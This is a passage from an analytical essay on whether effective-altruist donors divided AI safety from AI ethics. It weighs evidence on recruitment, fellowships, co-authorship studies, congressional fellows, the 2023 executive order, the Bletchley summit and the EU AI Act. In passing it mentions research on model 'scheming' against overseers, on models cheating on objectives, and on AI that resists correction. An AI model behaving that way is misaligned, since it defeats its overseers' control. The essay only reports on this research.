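AI ethics grew too, as its machine-learning researchers went from a single workshop to their own conference. Roytburg and Miller sorted papers from 2020 to 2025 and found slightly more with only ethics terms than with only safety terms. Campus recruitment for AI safety was expanding for much of that time. If it had been drawing most people away from AI ethics, there would probably be fewer ethics papers.

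Counting papers is an imperfect substitute for counting the people who work in a field. Company ethics teams shrank in 2022 and 2023, so jobs and papers may even have moved in opposite directions for a while. There is no estimate of full-time AI ethics staff comparable to the one for AI safety, and it would be harder to make because it would have to include law lecturers and philosophers who spend part of their time on algorithms. Counting new degree programmes would also be misleading, because a university can start a master's degree in AI ethics to meet student demand without creating many research jobs for its graduates.

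AI safety and AI ethics both grew, which makes it less likely that AI safety took most of its people from AI ethics. The supply of recruits also grew, probably because AI became more important and many more students wanted to study it, so one community could grow without the other shrinking. 80,000 Hours attributes part of AI safety's growth to the surge of interest that followed advanced language models, and the same surge presumably helped AI ethics.

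A growing field can still lose potential researchers to another field, though. Suppose AI ethics grew from 300 researchers to 1,500 while 220 others who would have joined it chose AI safety. Nobody looking at its conferences would suspect a loss, because the field would have grown fivefold, but it would have about 13% fewer researchers than the 1,720 it would otherwise have had.

The mix of people who join could also change without changing the total. Clubs such as Stanford's teach machine learning and recruit many of their members from among computer science students, so AI ethics might be gaining lawyers and sociologists while losing programmers who could test a hiring model for bias. To find out, someone would have to count new ethics researchers by degree subject and compare universities that had a well-funded safety group with those that did not.

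## Separate forums, fellowships and prizes

A student who chooses AI safety can learn the subject, publish, win grants and find a job without working with anyone from AI ethics. Transformer calls the institutions that make this possible a "parallel universe for knowledge creation". EA-linked donors fund many of them, but some existed before that funding, and AI ethics researchers have also built their own.

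### A career inside AI safety

Many alignment researchers publish first on LessWrong, a discussion site that Eliezer Yudkowsky founded in 2009, where a post gets detailed replies much sooner than a paper gets reviews. The site also carries posts on transhumanism and what Transformer calls "techno-eugenics". Gebru and Torres hold such ideas against the whole movement, so these posts might put off AI ethics researchers who visit. David Krueger, a professor in Montreal who works on AI safety, wrote on LessWrong that some claims its members make without evidence put off established machine-learning researchers too.

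Anyone can read the Alignment Forum, a more selective offshoot of LessWrong, but to become a member, a writer must first gain "significant trust" from existing members, for instance by posting a lot of good alignment work on LessWrong. The moderators say that working on alignment professionally is not enough. Referees at a machine-learning conference judge one paper, often without knowing who wrote it, whereas the forum's members judge a person's whole record in their own community. A professor with twenty years of published work on discrimination would have to start again on LessWrong. The rule doesn't single out AI ethics, though, because many people with jobs in AI safety would have to do the same.

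LessWrong is poor evidence for the strong version of the charge, because it is older than the organised effective altruism movement and a discussion site costs little to run. But Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit that runs it, later received grants from Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn's fund, so donors did help the site grow.

Training costs more, and donors matter more there. ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, teaches the machine-learning engineering needed for technical safety jobs. Open Philanthropy gave it about $1.04 million in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator*, which reproduces the grant text. Two months later, Open Philanthropy gave about $1.65 million to a London research centre where several safety groups work (Open Philanthropy's *London Initiative for Safe AI*, 2025). In 2021, it had paid $210,000 for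 student stipends on Stanford's summer fellowship in existential risk (Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*).

The skills ARENA teaches would be just as useful for testing a hiring model for bias. But according to the grant text, ARENA's purpose is to contribute "directly to AI alignment in technical roles". Its graduates also meet other people with that aim.

Transformer reports that a "tight circle of EA-aligned donors" funds ARENA and MATS, a mentoring fellowship. Applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years, and its admission rate is now nearly as low as Harvard's, so it has little need to persuade anyone to care about AI safety. It may affect the division more by putting the people it selects in the same offices, where they find their future co-authors.

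Open Philanthropy and the Future of Life Institute have also paid for doctoral fellowships. These probably isolate people less than the other programmes do, because a doctoral student still works in a university department and may share an office with someone who studies fairness. But students with their own funding depend less on a supervisor's grants, so they can work on alignment even if those grants are for something else.

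A prize can attract researchers who already have a job and a research topic. The $100,000 in awards that Gebru criticised was for papers at a workshop at NeurIPS, the conference where fairness researchers had held their own first workshop. A prize like this brings AI safety into a mainstream conference and gives machine-learning researchers an incentive to write about the sponsor's topic that they wouldn't have to write about discrimination.

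Researchers who complete these programmes can join a nonprofit whose staff have similar backgrounds. METR, which tests what leading AI models can do, has hired people from the AI companies and from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours. According to Transformer, safety researchers in the San Francisco area usually have close friends or partners at the other safety groups and companies. Academics often marry each other too, according to the article, but in AI safety the funders belong to the same social circle.

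### Why safety researchers stayed out of academia

Transformer's account of how the field became so insular gives several causes other than donors. The oldest is that academics didn't take the subject seriously. Krueger says most of them regarded alignment as "very fringe" until quite recently. Naomi Saphra, the interpretability researcher, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone "trying to recruit you to their religion". A student who wanted to write a doctorate on loss of control in 2010 would have struggled to find a supervisor, whatever donors were doing. This rejection came before the large grants and helps to explain why the first safety organisations were private. It explains less about the present, when safety is, in Saphra's words, a "super, super hot topic" in computer science departments.

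Many safety researchers also feel they have no time for academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety nonprofit Apollo Research, says that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which at the frontier of AI is like three years elsewhere. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, another nonprofit, says that someone who expects AGI to take off within two years might not want to spend that time writing. But machine-learning researchers of every kind, including those who study fairness, now post papers online before review. Slow publication can separate the two communities only if one is in much more of a hurry than the other, and that depends on what each expects AI to do.

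Access to models is another reason for researchers to leave universities. Training a leading model took more than 100,000 specialised chips in 2025, and only a closed model's developer can examine its internals. Krueger says many researchers therefore believe they must work in industry, though some company employees report having little more access than academics.

Joining a company also makes it harder to work with outsiders. Around 2022, companies such as OpenAI and DeepMind began to restrict what their staff could publish. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications. Even without any philanthropy, an academic with a conference deadline would have good reason to avoid a co-author whose employer may block the paper.

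Convenience was another reason to work apart. Krueger asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual places. One common answer was "All the people I want to talk to are already working with me." Other answers were that they didn't know how to write machine-learning papers or were too busy. None of these answers was about money or dislike of AI ethics. But researchers can ignore outside readers only if their pay doesn't depend on those readers. A junior academic who published only on a web forum would probably lose their job, while a researcher whose donor reads the same forum can carry on. So even if donors didn't create the wish to work apart, they probably made it much easier to act on.

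These reasons explain why safety researchers moved away from academia in general, including AI ethics. Researchers in natural language processing complain that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability "don't meaningfully engage" with academic venues and so reinvent existing methods. Another group of researchers compares studies of "scheming", in which a model secretly works against its overseers, with attempts fifty years ago to teach language to apes. They point out that a few overlapping authors from one close community write most of the scheming papers, and worry that these authors read too much into the results. Neither complaint is about discrimination or surveillance. If the safety community is equally cut off from fields it has no moral dispute with, hostility towards AI ethics can't be the main reason for its isolation.

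### Conferences for one community and for both

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, found no peer-reviewed conference devoted exclusively to AI safety, while AI ethics has had two since 2018. These are the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT), which grew out of the workshops that Barocas and Hardt started, and the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES). FAccT has taken sponsorship from technology companies, and in 2021 it suspended Google's sponsorship after the company dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its ethical-AI team with Gebru. The researchers who founded a conference on fairness had ordinary professional reasons to do so. Safety researchers could have had the same reasons for creating their own forums, so separate institutions are not in themselves a sign of a donor's influence.

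AIES began as a conference for both communities. The launch notice, ACM SIGAI's *New Conference* (2017), lists value alignment and data bias among the conference's concerns. The first meeting, in New Orleans in February 2018, opened with a public panel on the consequences of superhuman intelligence. The next morning, the economist Jason Furman chaired an hour-long session on value alignment, then another in the same room on bias and fairness. In the first session, Ryan Carey spoke about when an AI system that learns people's wishes might fail to accept correction. The second included a paper on unintended bias in programs that classify text. Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) spoke that afternoon on AI and civil rights.

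Two charities concerned with existential risk, the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), were among the six sponsors of this meeting (AIES's *Program Guide* (2018)). BERI, which supports university groups that work on existential risk, approved $20,000 for the conference in November 2017, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, and Tallinn gave BERI's grants programme about $5 million the following month. EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* reports that by July 2022 BERI had received over $7 million from Tallinn and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy. So a charity funded largely with money that critics object to supported a conference where safety and ethics researchers met. Both charities sponsored the conference again the next year, alongside backers including Google, Facebook, Amazon and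 the National Science Foundation (AIES's *Program Guide* (2019)).

The support was small, and it doesn't seem to have lasted. BERI's $20,000 was a fifth of what the FTX Future Fund later offered in prizes at a single safety workshop. The sponsors of this month's AIES meeting in Malmö are Google and IBM, according to AIES's *Ninth AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society* (2026). A gold sponsorship still costs $20,000 (AIES's *Sponsorship Opportunities*), which any of the large safety donors could easily afford.

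The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI) is a newer venue shared by the two fields. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. Attendance was free but by invitation, and people applied with a statement of interest or a proposed talk (Civic Tech Field Guide's *Conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)*). More than 800 researchers from 65 countries came to the second conference in 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm On AI Safety*. Its speakers included the founder of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a member of the human-rights group WITNESS (AI Ethics Lab's *Safety & Ethics Presentation at UNESCO, Paris*).

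The Future of Life Institute has given the association $3.8 million in general support. One grant was for $1.85 million, according to the institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025), and the other was for $1.95 million, according to its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026). Whether this is EA money depends on whether the $665 million cryptocurrency gift the institute received counts as EA money. A critic who includes that gift in the money that divided the field should also count the $3.8 million as money spent on bringing it together, though it is only about 0.6% of the gift.

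Other donors have made smaller grants that link AI safety and AI ethics. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund gave $170,000 in 2025 to Angelina Wang's Responsible AI Lab at Cornell (listed in Longterm Wiki's *General Support of BERI-SERI Collaboration*). Open Philanthropy paid $140,000 for a student-run conference on AGI with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, one of the hosts of the 2017 ethics fund (Longterm Wiki's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative*). It also gave $56,915 for a workshop on technical AI governance at ICML, a leading machine-learning conference, where it hoped researchers would talk with policy experts (Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative* (2025)). Open Philanthropy's two grants total about $197,000, compared with $2.7 million for the two training grants it made in early 2025.

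These grants are evidence against the idea that safety donors want to keep the communities apart. They are weaker evidence against the weak version of the charge, that the donors' money divided the communities whether or not anyone wanted that. A donor can fund an occasional joint conference and still widen the gap by funding the places where people work every day.

### Who writes with whom

The only large measurement of collaboration between the two communities comes from Roytburg and Miller, who presented their paper at IASEAI's second conference. They began with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences over six years, searched them for keywords, and used a language model to discard irrelevant results, which left 6,442. They then drew a network of coauthors, leaving out anyone with only one paper in the set.

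Roytburg and Miller report homophily of 83.1%, meaning that about five in six collaborations linked two people from the same community. They count 1,233 repeat authors who used only safety terms and 1,003 who used only ethics terms. If those people had chosen co-authors without regard to community, about half of their collaborations would have stayed inside one. The gap between 50% and 83% is large but hard to interpret, because Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they handled "mixed" authors, the 51% of repeat authors who had used both vocabularies, when calculating homophily.

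The paper's overall figure of 83.1% is consistent with a network of only two groups, with no separate category for mixed authors. The paper reports that 73.5% of safety researchers' collaborations and 68.2% of ethics researchers' stay within their own community. For every 100 collaborations between the two communities, there would then be about 277 within safety and 214 within ethics, which makes 491 out of 591, or 83.1%.

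But the two groups must include some people who used both vocabularies. If every author had written only safety papers or only ethics papers, no collaboration could cross between the groups, because a joint paper would give at least one of its authors a mixed record. Yet about 17% of collaborations do cross. The most likely explanation is that Roytburg and Miller sorted authors by a looser rule for this step, perhaps by which vocabulary each person used more. If so, they were wrong to describe these authors as "exclusively focused" on one subject.

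The method also produces some homophily by itself. When two people write a paper together about how models cheat on their objectives, the paper links them in the network and also pushes both towards the safety label. They would look like members of one community even if they had met by chance. Roytburg and Miller test their result by shuffling the labels among authors, but shuffling also breaks this link between co-authorship and label, so part of the difference they find between the real and shuffled labels may come from the method. Labels based on something other than joint papers, such as each author's department or earlier work, would avoid the problem.

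Distances in the co-authorship network suggest a weaker division. Only 16.9% of pairs with one safety and one ethics researcher are connected through five or fewer co-authorship steps, compared with an expected 21.5% if the labels were random. But the figure is 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers and 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers. An ethics researcher is thus slightly more likely to have a short connection to a randomly chosen safety researcher than to another ethics researcher. AI ethics seems to be a scattered field, perhaps because it draws on so many disciplines, and this accounts for some of the distance.

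Roytburg and Miller also warn that the links between the two communities are fragile, because the best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest paths between the communities. But the figure is still 52.9% when the community labels are shuffled, so most of this dependence on a few people comes from the co-author network as a whole rather than from the divide between the communities.

The study is even less informative about the community that EA donors fund. Its safety keywords include "explainability", "testing" and "validation", so a researcher who explains loan decisions to bank customers could count as a safety researcher with no connection to MATS. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much EA-funded work appears. FAccT and AIES supply 1,349 of the 6,442 papers, while Roytburg and Miller include only one conference for safety, which is mostly about security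 and supplies 112. The people missing from the data are probably among the most isolated, so the average could understate the EA-funded community's distance from AI ethics.

The data also don't include who paid for the research, and Roytburg and Miller combined all six years into one network. Their result therefore can't show whether funded authors collaborate differently from others, or whether the gap widened as grants grew. Roytburg and Miller have published their code and data, so someone else could at least calculate homophily year by year.

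### How often each field discusses the other

Researchers can discuss each other's work without writing papers together. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh looked for such discussion in 3,555 papers. Their 1,775 ethics papers are everything FAccT and AIES had published by July 2025. Their 1,780 safety papers come from peer-reviewed publications and the websites of 35 safety labs and individual researchers, so they include preprints that Roytburg and Miller had excluded.

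A language model, GPT-6 Luna, read each paper and scored it from 1 to 4 on two questions. One was how seriously the paper deals with the other field's positions. The other was how far it combines the two fields' concerns in one framework. Scores of 1 and 2 counted as low, which gives four kinds of paper:

| How the paper treats the other field | Ethics papers | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Engages little and combines little | 96% | 95% |
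| Engages with its positions but mostly to reject them | 1.5% | 0.3% |
| Combines some of its concerns but does not discuss its positions | 1.4% | 2.7% |
| Discusses its positions and combines the two | 1.2% | 2.1% |

Overall, 95.4% of the papers fall in the first row, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call disengagement. They describe it as a deliberate refusal to deal with the disagreement, but the scores can't show whether anyone refused. A paper that proposes a fairer way to rank job applicants and never mentions loss of control would score 1 on both questions, even if its authors admire safety research. A paper that cites the other field in passing also counts as disengaged, and 25% of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers refer to the other field at least once.

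The study also lacks a comparison with other neighbouring fields. Most scientific papers address a narrow problem and don't discuss another field's priorities. If 95% of privacy papers also didn't engage with fairness research, the 95.4% figure would reflect normal specialisation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also count everything at AIES as AI ethics, so Carey's safety paper from the first meeting is an ethics paper in their data.

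Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh checked the model's scores against their own for 272 papers, including all 172 that it had not initially classed as disengaged. Agreement was modest at first, at 0.48 for engagement and 0.38 for combining the fields, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They then read the model's reasons wherever they disagreed with it and changed their own scores when the reasons persuaded them. This raised agreement to 0.68 and 0.62, so the higher figures are not an independent check. They also checked only 100 of the more than 3,300 papers that the model had initially classed as disengaged, so they could have missed some that do engage. Even so, serious discussion between the fields would look common only if the model were wrong about a great many papers.

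The few papers that do engage differ by field. Ethics papers are more than four times as likely as safety papers to reject the other field's approach outright, and safety papers are nearly twice as likely to try to join the two. Ethics researchers might be more confrontational because safety has more money and public attention, or because they think some of its central claims are false. With only 32 confrontational papers in all, the counts are weak evidence, but they don't fit the idea that donors have paid safety researchers to attack AI ethics.

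Papers that join the fields are mostly about values, such as whose preferences a model should learn. None of these 59 papers deals with making models robust against attack, while about a fifth of the disengaged papers do. Technical specialists in both fields may have little need to discuss each other's priorities.

Neither Roytburg and Miller nor Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh studied funding, so neither study can show whether donors caused the separation. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh say private money may be one of the main causes of confrontation between the fields, but they leave open whether some funders encourage it more than others.

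Separate institutions can keep a division going regardless of who started it. Someone who trained at ARENA, works at a safety nonprofit and gets comments on the Alignment Forum can have a good career without reading a FAccT paper, and a FAccT regular can ignore the forum. Neither has to dislike the other, and new students will mostly learn from one of them. The grants to training programmes and research centres give the weak version of the charge a plausible mechanism, but its supporters still need to show that it changes who works with whom. They could start by using Roytburg and Miller's data to compare former MATS and ARENA fellows with applicants who narrowly missed a place.

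## Policy staff, government bodies and the framing of AI risk

EA-linked donors also fund research at think tanks and pay the salaries of advisers who work inside government offices. Critics say these advisers have led governments to worry about extinction and neglect discrimination and surveillance. A senator who takes on a donor-funded adviser gives that person access, but access does not by itself change policy. The adviser affects the agenda if the senator holds a hearing on rogue AI that would not otherwise have taken place, and affects the outcome only if a law turns out differently as a result. Journalists have found a lot of evidence that these advisers have access, but much less evidence that they have changed laws.

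### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, was running an inquiry into how to regulate AI. Lazzaro (2023) noted in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* that each of Schumer's three main allies on the subject had one of these fellows. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was behind a plan to license AI, also had a fellow, who had come straight from OpenAI. According to Politico, critics feared that the fellows' network would "divert Congress from more immediate rules" that technology companies would dislike.

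The fellows came through the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that trains people with technical knowledge for about ten weeks and then pays them to spend a year or two in a government office or think tank. Most earn $105,000 a year. Open Philanthropy incubated the programme and gave almost $3 million for its 2022 class. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy (*Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?*, 2023) that fellows and their hosts decide what to work on, and that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence particular policies. The topics he mentioned included auditing AI tools for equity, a central concern of AI ethics.

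Zwetsloot's answer deals with instructions from donors, but a fellow who already shares a donor's outlook doesn't need them. Horizon says it doesn't screen applicants for ideology. In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, a person close to the institute said that the fellows disagree about effective altruism, and some have published essays against its apocalyptic arguments. The newspaper counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones.

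It is hard to tell how much of Horizon's money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, a profile compiled from tax filings, lists gifts totaling about $30 million, including $11.8 million from Good Ventures. Another $17 million or so came through three large charities that manage giving accounts for other people, so the filings don't show who chose to support Horizon. The couple's share could be anywhere from about two-fifths to nearly all of the $30 million.

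The fellows' clearest link to a particular policy is to controls on exporting advanced chips to China. Two fellows worked on export controls, one at a House committee and the other at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them. Senator Jim Banks, who had hosted a fellow, introduced a bill in August 2025 to put American buyers of such chips ahead of foreign ones. His office did not answer when the Washington Examiner asked whether the fellow had helped with it. Many effective altruists want these controls, but so do national security hawks who have no interest in rogue AI. The controls neither help nor harm job applicants rejected by an algorithm, which is a concern of AI ethics.

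Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, calls it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on rules that matter to their funders. That objection holds whatever the fellows believe, and it applies to other donors too. Winters (2022), in *Playing Both Sides*, reported that Schmidt Futures, the philanthropic initiative of Google's former chief executive Eric Schmidt, had indirectly paid the salaries of staff at the White House science office. Schmidt had large investments in AI companies. If EA donors had not funded fellows, other wealthy people could have paid for some of the same positions.

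Companies can also afford to lobby lawmakers. Lazzaro reported that five of the largest technology companies spent nearly $69 million on federal lobbying in 2022, about 26 times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. But fellows work in the office every day and don't have to ask for a meeting as lobbyists do.

### Think tanks and the 2023 executive order

Jason Matheny connects several of the institutions that critics write about. He founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, which received $97 million from Open Philanthropy between 2019 and 2021. He then worked in the Biden White House and later headed RAND, a much older and larger think tank. According to records described in the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), while in the White House he hired Benjamin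 Buchanan from his old centre to help with AI policy. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so donors didn't pay for his time in office.

Buchanan became one of the main designers of the chip export restrictions. He told the newspaper that he had followed all the ethics rules and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". The article acknowledges the selection problem, so a critic would still need some reason to think that if someone else had funded the centre, Buchanan would have given different advice or the White House would have hired someone with different views.

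The evidence about RAND goes further because it concerns the wording of a policy. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023 for work on the risks of advanced AI. That December, Politico reported that RAND staff had supplied substantial written drafts for Biden's executive order on AI, mostly for section 4, which required developers of very powerful models to report on their training and safety tests. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, wrote to Matheny demanding an explanation. He claimed the order contained all six recommendations a RAND official had made to Congress a month before Biden signed it.

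A RAND spokesperson said that RAND had only provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden's Executive Order* (2023) reports that the spokesperson also said RAND exists to research important topics and share the results. But Matheny had told his staff in October 2023 that RAND's analyses had "informed" the coming order. He had some reason to flatter them, and the six matching recommendations may also have had other supporters. Even so, donor-funded experts very probably helped decide what section 4 required.

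They did not push out other subjects, as the order also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to fight bias in AI, had argued that talk of hypothetical dangers shifts money and legislative attention away from existing harms, but she welcomed the order as "quite comprehensive". Cruz, who was looking for RAND's influence, was angry that the order addressed present harms, which was the opposite of the AI ethics critics' complaint. He described it as an attempt to police misinformation through "woke" safety standards, and he thought RAND a natural partner because it had researched misinformation for the government before.

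Cruz also wrongly called Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of OpenAI and Anthropic. Moskovitz did invest in Anthropic in 2021. The newspaper reports that he moved his stake, by then worth about $500 million, to his charity in 2025 to avoid the appearance of a conflict of interest.

### The summit at Bletchley Park

The British government's AI Safety Summit in November 2023 is better evidence that people worried about catastrophe influenced an agenda. Rishi Sunak announced it in June, just after hundreds of scientists and executives had signed a one-sentence letter comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war (ITPro Today, *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit*, 2023). Politico reported in September that people close to effective altruism were helping to shape Sunak's plans. By October he was urging other countries to describe AI as capable of "catastrophic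 harm", according to Milligan and Deutsch's *U.K. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak pushes countries to label AI as capable* (2023).

Three of the summit's four round-table discussions about risks dealt with subjects connected to existential risk, and the fourth combined democracy, human rights, civil rights and fairness. The organisers explained beforehand that they didn't mean to play down bias, misinformation or job losses, but thought existing international talks and national governments were better placed to deal with them. This is a reasonable way to plan a two-day meeting of governments, because one country can more easily regulate a discriminatory hiring tool alone than a dangerous model that anyone can use from abroad. It is less reassuring to critics who think the existing talks were making no progress.

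Donors contributed to this agenda, since the Center for AI Safety, which organised the letter, had received Open Philanthropy grants. But the letter got attention because its signatories included the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as well as Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had left Google in May to warn about AI. GPT-4 had come out in March, and some government would probably have held a meeting about the dangers of advanced AI that year even if the center had never existed, though perhaps with a different balance of topics.

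The summit's organisers also did not control how other governments used the vocabulary. Kamala Harris, then vice-president, used her visit to broaden the definition of AI risk. In his letter, Cruz quotes her naming false information among the greatest threats to democracy, and defining the risks of AI to include harm to individuals, communities and the most vulnerable people as well as to humanity as a whole.

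### What happened to the rules

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, before most politicians had heard of large language models. The proposal focused on discrimination and surveillance in uses such as hiring, lending and policing. Legislators concerned about powerful models later added rules for general-purpose models, with extra duties for those that could pose "systemic risk". The finished Act, like Biden's order, covered the main concerns of both communities.

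Both kinds of rule have since met opposition. Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office in January 2025, ending both its civil rights provisions and its reporting requirements. The next month the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and said that it would not focus on bias. Ministers presented that decision as part of a plan for national security and economic growth, and in June the American government also took "safety" out of its own institute's name, calling it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The British decision was therefore not clearly a victory for the narrow meaning of AI safety.

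The timing of the European rules fits the critics' prediction more closely. The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models in August 2026, when companies were also due to start meeting the Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as those that rank job applicants. The EU postponed those duties to December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. Peter Norwood of Finance Watch, a group that campaigns on financial regulation, warned that under the proposed changes a biased model could deny someone a loan without the person knowing (Euronews, 2025). The dates alone do not show that donors persuaded Europe to put catastrophe first.

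The people who pressed for the delay had other aims. The Commission said member states had been slow to implement the law and companies needed time to adapt. Businesses had complained that overlapping rules made it harder to compete with American and Asian rivals, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Verdict (2025) mentions a letter from 46 chief executives, Trump's tariff threats, and the more than €151 million that technology companies spent lobbying in Brussels in 2025. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU’s roll-back* (2026) traces the proposals to positions that large technology companies had taken. Both organisations campaign against corporate lobbying, so they had good reason to look for rich people behind the delay. They blame the companies, the Trump administration and the European far right.

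The same interests also wanted weaker rules on catastrophic risk. CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Apple and Google, welcomed the delay but complained that the Commission had not raised the computing-power threshold at which a model counts as a systemic risk. A higher threshold would exempt more models. The American government lobbied against the code of practice that accompanies the rules on general-purpose models. Those rules were weakened less than the high-risk duties because of timing, not because the companies preferred them. Developers had already had to comply with them for a year when enforcement began, while the high-risk duties had not yet started and so were easier to delay.

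Lawmakers have also kept passing rules on present harms since catastrophe from AI became a common political topic. In September 2026, California banned employers from relying solely on an AI system to decide to fire someone, about a year after it adopted a law on catastrophic risks from the most powerful models.

### Whether talk of extinction crowds out present harms

Many critics argue that talk of extinction does harm by using up attention. *Nature* made this case in a June 2023 editorial, and *Big bang, low bar*, a published reply, quotes its demand that people "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". If these critics are right, effective-altruist money could harm AI ethics by drawing attention away from it, even without taking researchers or grants from it.

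Interest in AI ethics mostly did not fall in the spring of 2023, when warnings about extinction reached the front pages, as it should have if attention were a fixed quantity. Google searches for prominent ethics researchers such as Gebru, Buolamwini and Emily Bender stayed about as common as before or increased. Their Twitter accounts gained followers at least as fast as before, and several ethics advocates saw sudden jumps. Between June and November, members of Congress from both parties introduced bills on workers' rights, deepfakes, privacy and election interference.

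Foundations also kept giving. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation awarded Buolamwini's Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, following a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. It gave Gebru's institute $1.1 million over two years, compared with $1 million over three years in 2021. Grants take months to arrange, though, so these may reflect decisions made before the warnings. Follower counts also can't settle whether the ethics researchers would have gained even more followers if nobody had mentioned extinction, because ChatGPT was drawing attention to every kind of AI risk.

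An experiment can test whether reading about AI's existential risks distracts people from its immediate harms, at least among ordinary readers. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three surveys between February and June 2024 with a total of 10,800 people, mostly Americans. They divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines with short summaries about AI as a threat to humanity, another read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. They used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the groups' reading would differ in topic but not in style.

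Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how much the ratings of the group that read about existential threats differed from the control group's. A P-value is the chance of a difference at least that large if the headlines had no effect. Researchers usually call a difference statistically significant if its P-value is below 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P-values here for the large number of hypotheses they tested.

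| What people rated | Survey | Scale | Difference | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | February | 1–5 | +0.28 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | June | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | June | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
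| Likelihood of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | June | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The headlines about extinction made people more worried about extinction, but did not consistently make them less worried about immediate harms. In February, they made people more worried about immediate harms too. In the June survey, people in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

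The May result on impact fits Hoes and Gilardi's conclusion least well. Readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms almost half a point lower, as the critics would expect, and the result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. It didn't recur in June, when the sample was larger. But the June survey wasn't an exact repeat, because participants rated all the statements in each category, while those in May had rated one chosen at random. Averaging the two results gives a fall of about 0.16 points on a ten-point scale, which is small enough to be chance. The experiments make a large distraction effect unlikely but don't rule out a small one.

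The survey results are also a weak guide to how lawmakers behave. A survey participant can rate every harm at eight out of ten, but a committee chair with time for one hearing has to choose. Long-term risks could therefore crowd out hearings on bias even if every member of a legislature remained just as worried about it. Lawmakers also hear the same warnings for months from advisers and lobbyists they know, whereas participants read five headlines and answered straight away. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. Records of how committees divided their hearings before and after a fellow arrived would be a better test.

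Some people who want stronger AI rules have concluded that warning about extinction is a poor way to win public support. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages and argue that warnings about existential risk have not produced lasting public pressure, while concern rises when people hear about AI's effects on jobs, relationships and mental health. Several of them work for the Seismic Foundation or a campaign agency, so they have a professional interest in finding messages that work. If other campaigners follow their advice, money meant to prevent catastrophe will increasingly pay for publicity about present harms, though not necessarily the ones AI ethics researchers consider most important.

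### The industry's version of the charge

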